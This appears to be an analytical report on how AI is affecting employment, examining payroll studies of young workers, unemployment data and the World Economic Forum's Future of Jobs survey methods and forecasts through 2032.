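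Layoffs of all kinds are currently rare. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of payrolls. Goldman's economists expect another year of little hiring and little firing before AI displaces more workers. Low adoption is another reason to expect a delay. The 2023 note assumed the effects would begin once about half of businesses had adopted generative AI, but only 25% of US workplaces used AI of any kind in the latest Census Bureau survey.

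People who lose jobs in AI-exposed occupations have had a harder time finding work than might be suggested by Briggs's forecast, which assumes that most displaced workers find new jobs within a year. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study by Briggs's colleague Pierfrancesco Mei of more than 15,000 Americans who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Since 2025, workers from AI-exposed jobs have needed about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new job, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. These results are early, and the survey leaves out people who never got a first job.

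### Young workers and the wider labour market

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for about one in six American workers (Fortune, 2026). They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and followed employment from ChatGPT's release to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left a gap of 19% (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from 15% a year earlier.

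The gap seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people. Experienced workers show no comparable shortfall, and the declines are largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Critics have blamed high interest rates, remote work and over-hiring by technology companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after accounting for interest rates and remote work and excluding technology firms, and it kept widening after interest rates had peaked.

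The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the effect is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Their estimates also depend more on the choice of statistical model once they account for changes in each firm's overall hiring.

Studies of graduates disagree too. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that the new graduates most exposed to AI initially have 5 percentage points lower employment and 13% lower earnings, partly because they move into worse-paid sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees.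 Both results could be right, because a graduate in a badly paid job isn't unemployed, and an average over all graduates can hide losses in the most exposed subjects.

There is still no clear effect of AI on employment across the whole workforce. The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the mix of occupations because it expects large-scale automation to shrink the share of workers in the jobs most at risk. The first edition of its analysis covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, its researchers write in an article for Brookings, a think tank. They found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI was widespread at work, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). In the latest edition, from October 2026, they again found no clear link between AI use and employment, EconoTimes reports.

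Unemployment data are consistent with this. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. These national figures are compatible with the gap in the ADP data because workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of the labour force. A company that keeps its experienced programmers but hires fewer beginners also changes the national mix of occupations very little.

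## The World Economic Forum's employer surveys

The World Economic Forum bases its forecasts on surveys of employers, whereas McKinsey and Goldman Sachs estimate which tasks machines could do. Executives at large companies tell the Forum which roles they expect to grow or shrink in their own workforce over the next four or five years. The Forum scales up their answers using employment statistics.

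In principle, surveying employers avoids a weakness of the task-based estimates. An employer who expects to need fewer clerks has presumably considered the price of the software, the demand for the company's products and the cost of redundancies, none of which appear in a list of tasks. But the results are hard to scale up, because about 1,500 companies have to represent more than a billion workers.

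### Jobs gained and lost by 2032

In the newest edition, published on 3 December 2026, the World Economic Forum forecasts that trends in technology, geopolitics, the economy, demographics, and climate and energy will create 217 million jobs and displace 128 million by 2032. AI is the largest single cause of both, but its forecast net effect is a gain of only 0.4 million jobs.

Gibson (2026), in *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs*, breaks that figure down into about 19 million jobs created and 18 million displaced. AI therefore accounts for about 9% of jobs created and 14% of those displaced. The net gain is too small to tell whether AI will add or remove jobs, because it would become a loss if displacement were just 3% higher than employers expect.

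Two years earlier, *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (World Economic Forum, 2025) projected that AI and information processing would create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million. Expected displacement has since doubled. The newer estimate covers only about a quarter more workers, so most of the increase reflects a change in what employers expect.

Some news agencies attributed the total entirely to AI. The headline of IANS's *AI to create 217 million jobs, displace 128 million workers by 2032* (2026) overstates AI's part in job creation about elevenfold and in displacement about sevenfold. The German agency dpa-AFX, in *WEF* (2026), attributed the net gain of 89 million jobs to the upheaval caused by AI. Growing working-age populations contribute far more to the net gain than AI does, at 11.2 million jobs, although only 24% of employers named them as an important trend. Climate and energy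 trends add another 10.1 million.

The roles that gain the most jobs have little to do with AI. Gibson lists agricultural workers (12 million more), construction trades workers (10 million) and nurses (8 million). Cashiers lose the most jobs (11 million), followed by stock-keeping clerks and administrative assistants (5 million each). Technology roles are at both ends of the percentage rankings. Employers expect the number of AI and machine learning specialists to grow by 38% and the number of web developers to fall by 22%, but both occupations are too small to affect the total much.

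Many of the new jobs would be out of reach for people who lose their old ones. For the first time, the Forum compared the skills each declining role needs with those of other roles, and found that 44% of the closest matches were declining too. Cashiers had no close match among the growing roles in the survey. Web developers are better off because their work resembles that of full-stack engineers, who build the visible and hidden parts of a website. Employers also expect that 64 of every 100 workers will need training by 2032 and that 14 of them are unlikely to get it, up from 11 in the 2025 edition.

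### How the answers become a world total

No employer forecasts 217 million jobs. The total comes from a calculation that the World Economic Forum sets out in the appendix to the 2025 edition. For that edition, human resources chiefs, strategy chiefs and chief executives filled in a questionnaire of 38 questions between May and September 2024. They sorted their companies' roles into four groups, with up to five roles in each:

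- main roles that they expected to grow
- main roles that they expected to shrink
- main roles that they expected to stay stable
- small but strategically important roles that they expected to grow

The employers then estimated what share of their staff worked in each group and how much the growing and shrinking groups would change by 2030. For each role, the Forum averaged the answers of the employers who named it, counting a stable role as zero growth.

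Suppose 40 employers name the same role, and it makes up the same share of staff at each of them. Twenty expect it to grow by 20%, ten expect no change, and ten expect it to shrink by 10%. Averaged across all 40, that is 10% growth and 2.5% decline. If the role has 10 million employees worldwide, the estimate is a million jobs created and 250,000 displaced, a net gain of 750,000. The expected growth rate is a simple mean, so a company with 600 employees can influence it as much as one with 60,000.

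The Forum took the number of employees in each occupation from the ILO. The ILO's data had no breakdown by occupation for China, so the Forum assumed that China has the same mix of occupations as the rest of the world. This raised the total from 2.18 to 2.76 billion employees, so about a fifth of the total is based on that assumption. The Forum then left out every role that too few employers had named, which removed 1.58 billion employees and left 1.18 billion.

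Farming shows how much the scaling matters. The 2025 edition forecast a gain of 35 million farmworker jobs, 45% of the total net gain of 78 million. The occupation employs more than 200 million people, so each percentage point of expected growth adds more than two million jobs. But the survey targeted companies with at least 500 employees, and many farmworkers work on small farms or without a formal contract. The 2027 edition forecasts a gain of only 12 million jobs for agricultural workers. If both editions define the occupation the same way, its forecast gain has fallen by 23 million in two years, about twice as much as the total net gain has risen.

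### Six editions and three changes of sign

The Forum has published six editions since 2016, and the net result has switched between loss and gain three times.

| Edition | Employers | Their workers | Period | Created | Displaced | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 371 | 13 million | 2015–2020 | 2 million | 7 million | −5 million |
| 2018 | 313 | 15 million | 2018–2022 | 133 million | 75 million | +58 million |
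| 2020 | 291 | 7.7 million | 2020–2025 | 97 million | 85 million | +12 million |
| 2023 | 803 | 11.3 million | 2023–2027 | 69 million | 83 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | 1,043 | 14.1 million | 2025–2030 | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million |
| 2027 | over 1,500 | 24 million | 2027–2032 | 217 million | 128 million | +89 million |

The totals in the last column differ in scope, so the rise from a gain of 58 million jobs in 2018 to a gain of 89 million in 2027 does not show growing optimism. The 2016 total covers only 15 economies. The 2018 and 2020 totals count jobs affected by a new division of labour between people and machines. The *Future of Jobs Report 2023* (World Economic Forum, 2023) widened the scope to include the green transition, supply chains and the state of the economy.

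The number of workers on which the totals are based has also changed. It was 673 million in 2023. The appendix to the 2025 edition gives 1.18 billion, which is consistent with 170 million new jobs equaling 14% of employment (170 million / 0.14 is about 1.2 billion). In the 2027 edition, 89 million jobs equal 6%, which implies a base of about 1.5 billion, or between 1.4 and 1.6 billion allowing for rounding.

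The Forum describes both the 14% and the 6% as shares of "today's total employment", but the 2025 edition covers about a third of the roughly 3.6 billion people who have work, and the 2027 edition about two-fifths. The 89 million is about 2.5% of everyone in work.

A larger base can't turn a loss into a gain, so it doesn't explain the change from −14 million in 2023 to +78 million in 2025. Employers may have become more hopeful. In the 2023 edition they named slow growth, supply shortages and the rising cost of living as the main causes of job losses, and those pressures had eased somewhat by the next survey. But the Forum had also changed its questions in two ways that probably raised the total.

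In 2023, employers gave the share of their workforce in each group of roles now and the share they expected in 2027. Shares are a poor measure of growth because the total workforce can change too. For example, a company with 300 people in growing roles, 200 in shrinking roles and 500 in stable roles might expect to have 440, 160 and 500 respectively, a 10% increase in total staff. The growing roles would rise from 30% to 40% of the workforce, and the shrinking roles would fall from 20% to about 14.5%. Subtracting the fall from the rise gives a net gain of only 4.5%. The 2025 questionnaire asked for growth and decline directly, which would give the full 10%.

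The Forum also changed the groups of roles it asked about. The 2023 questionnaire had six groups, two each for growing, shrinking and stable roles. The 2025 version dropped the groups for small strategic roles that were stable or shrinking, so an employer could name up to ten growing roles but only five shrinking ones. It is unclear how much this added to the 78 million, because the Forum did not publish results from asking the same employers both sets of questions.

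### Forecasts of automation checked against later surveys

The Forum's job totals are as hard to check as McKinsey's, but its surveys contain one forecast that is easier to test. In each edition from 2018 to 2025, employers estimated the share of their companies' work that machines already did and the share machines would do a few years later.

| Edition | Machines' share at the time | Forecast |
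|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |
| 2025 | 22%, plus 30% shared with people | About a third, plus a third shared, by 2030 |

Employers expected much faster automation than they later reported. In 2018 they forecast that machines' share of work would rise by 13 percentage points by 2022, but the 2023 edition found a rise of only five. The comparison is approximate because the 2018 question was about hours of work and the 2023 question was about tasks. In 2020 employers expected the share to rise by 14 points in five years, but after almost three years it had risen by one. The World Economic Forum acknowledged the slow pace in the 2023 edition, and employers lowered their forecast to 42% by 2027.

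It is harder to tell whether machines' share of tasks reached the 47% forecast for 2025, because the Forum changed the question that year. Earlier editions had divided all tasks between people and machines, but the 2025 edition also let employers say that both did a task together. Employers assigned 47% of tasks mainly to people, 22% mainly to technology and 30% to a combination. For the forecast to be right, employers using the old categories would have had to count about five-sixths of the combined work as machine work (22% + 25% = 47%), which seems unlikely. If they had split it evenly, the machines' share would have been 37%.

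This record is a reason to distrust the dates employers give for automation, but it doesn't show that their current dates are too early. Employers made the 2018 and 2020 forecasts before ChatGPT existed, and they answered the 2023 survey within months of its release. AI has improved a lot since then, and executives who remember that automation came later than forecast could now give dates that are too late. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey, 73% of employers planned to speed up automation, down from 80% in 2023.

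Employers' expectations for particular occupations can also change quickly. In 2023, they expected moderate growth in the number of graphic designers. Two years later, they expected a decline steep enough to place the job just outside the ten fastest-declining roles, a change the Forum linked to generative AI.

### What employers can and can't know

The best argument for the surveys is that employers make many of the decisions being forecast. The World Economic Forum holds that the choices of business and political leaders will determine the future of work. A hospital manager, for example, knows whether the hospital will use time saved on paperwork to treat more patients or to cut staff.

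Each manager, however, knows about only one organization. Ten supermarket chains may each expect to grow by taking customers from the other nine. Each forecast could be reasonable on its own, but they can't all come true, and the Forum's calculation doesn't correct for this. The surveys also leave out companies that don't exist yet, which will create some of the new kinds of work. Few executives would say in a survey that they expect their own company to be bankrupt by 2032.

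The Forum distributes the questionnaire through its own network and through partners such as business schools and employers' associations. It does not select employers at random, so the results have no ordinary margin of error. The Forum states that the report does not cover small enterprises or informal work, and that its conclusions "should not be treated as comprehensive". The 2023 edition went further, warning that extending the results beyond the 673 million employees it covered would require unfounded assumptions about labour markets. The next edition's assumption about China looks like one of these.

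Leaving out small companies matters because the Forum's own data suggest that their expectations differ from those of large ones. In the 2025 edition, 16% of companies with fewer than 1,000 employees expected AI to affect them little, compared with 6% of those with more than 50,000. The smaller companies were also more likely to expect wages to take up a growing share of revenue (57% compared with 47%). The survey was designed for companies with at least 500 employees, so even these smaller companies are large by ordinary standards. The expectations of a family shop or a village workshop could differ much more.

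The totals also reflect what employers expect, and their stated plans match those totals only loosely. The 2027 edition forecasts 6% more jobs, but only a quarter of employers expect to increase permanent hiring. *1 in 7 workers at risk despite 89m net jobs gain* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 59% intend to redesign jobs and 50% to move staff from declining to growing roles. These answers could be consistent with the forecast if the growth is concentrated in a few companies or in temporary work, but they more naturally suggest that most employers have no firm plans to expand.

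Tilo also reports that 49% of employers regard people early in their careers as increasingly important to their strategy. That is hard to reconcile with the fall in young workers' employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in AI-exposed occupations. The survey is global and forward-looking, while their payroll data cover past employment in one country, so employers may still act on what they say. However, employers can praise young workers in a questionnaire without taking on the expense of hiring them.

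Executives sound more pessimistic when asked about AI alone. UK Malayalee (2026) describes a Forum paper from January 2026 in which 54% of executives expected AI to eliminate existing jobs and only 24% expected it to create new ones. The 2027 edition nevertheless forecasts that AI will create slightly more jobs than it displaces, with a net gain of 0.4 million. These results are compatible because the percentages count executives while the totals count jobs, and a few large occupations can outweigh many small ones. A reader who saw only the 54% would expect a heavy net loss rather than the almost unchanged total in the forecast.

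The same January paper describes four possible futures for 2030 instead of calculating a single total, because business leaders were still divided about where AI was heading (World Economic Forum, *Jobs and the Future of Work*, 2026). In one, called "supercharged progress", AI raises productivity and workers move quickly into new roles, but social safety nets fail to keep up. Another is the "age of displacement".
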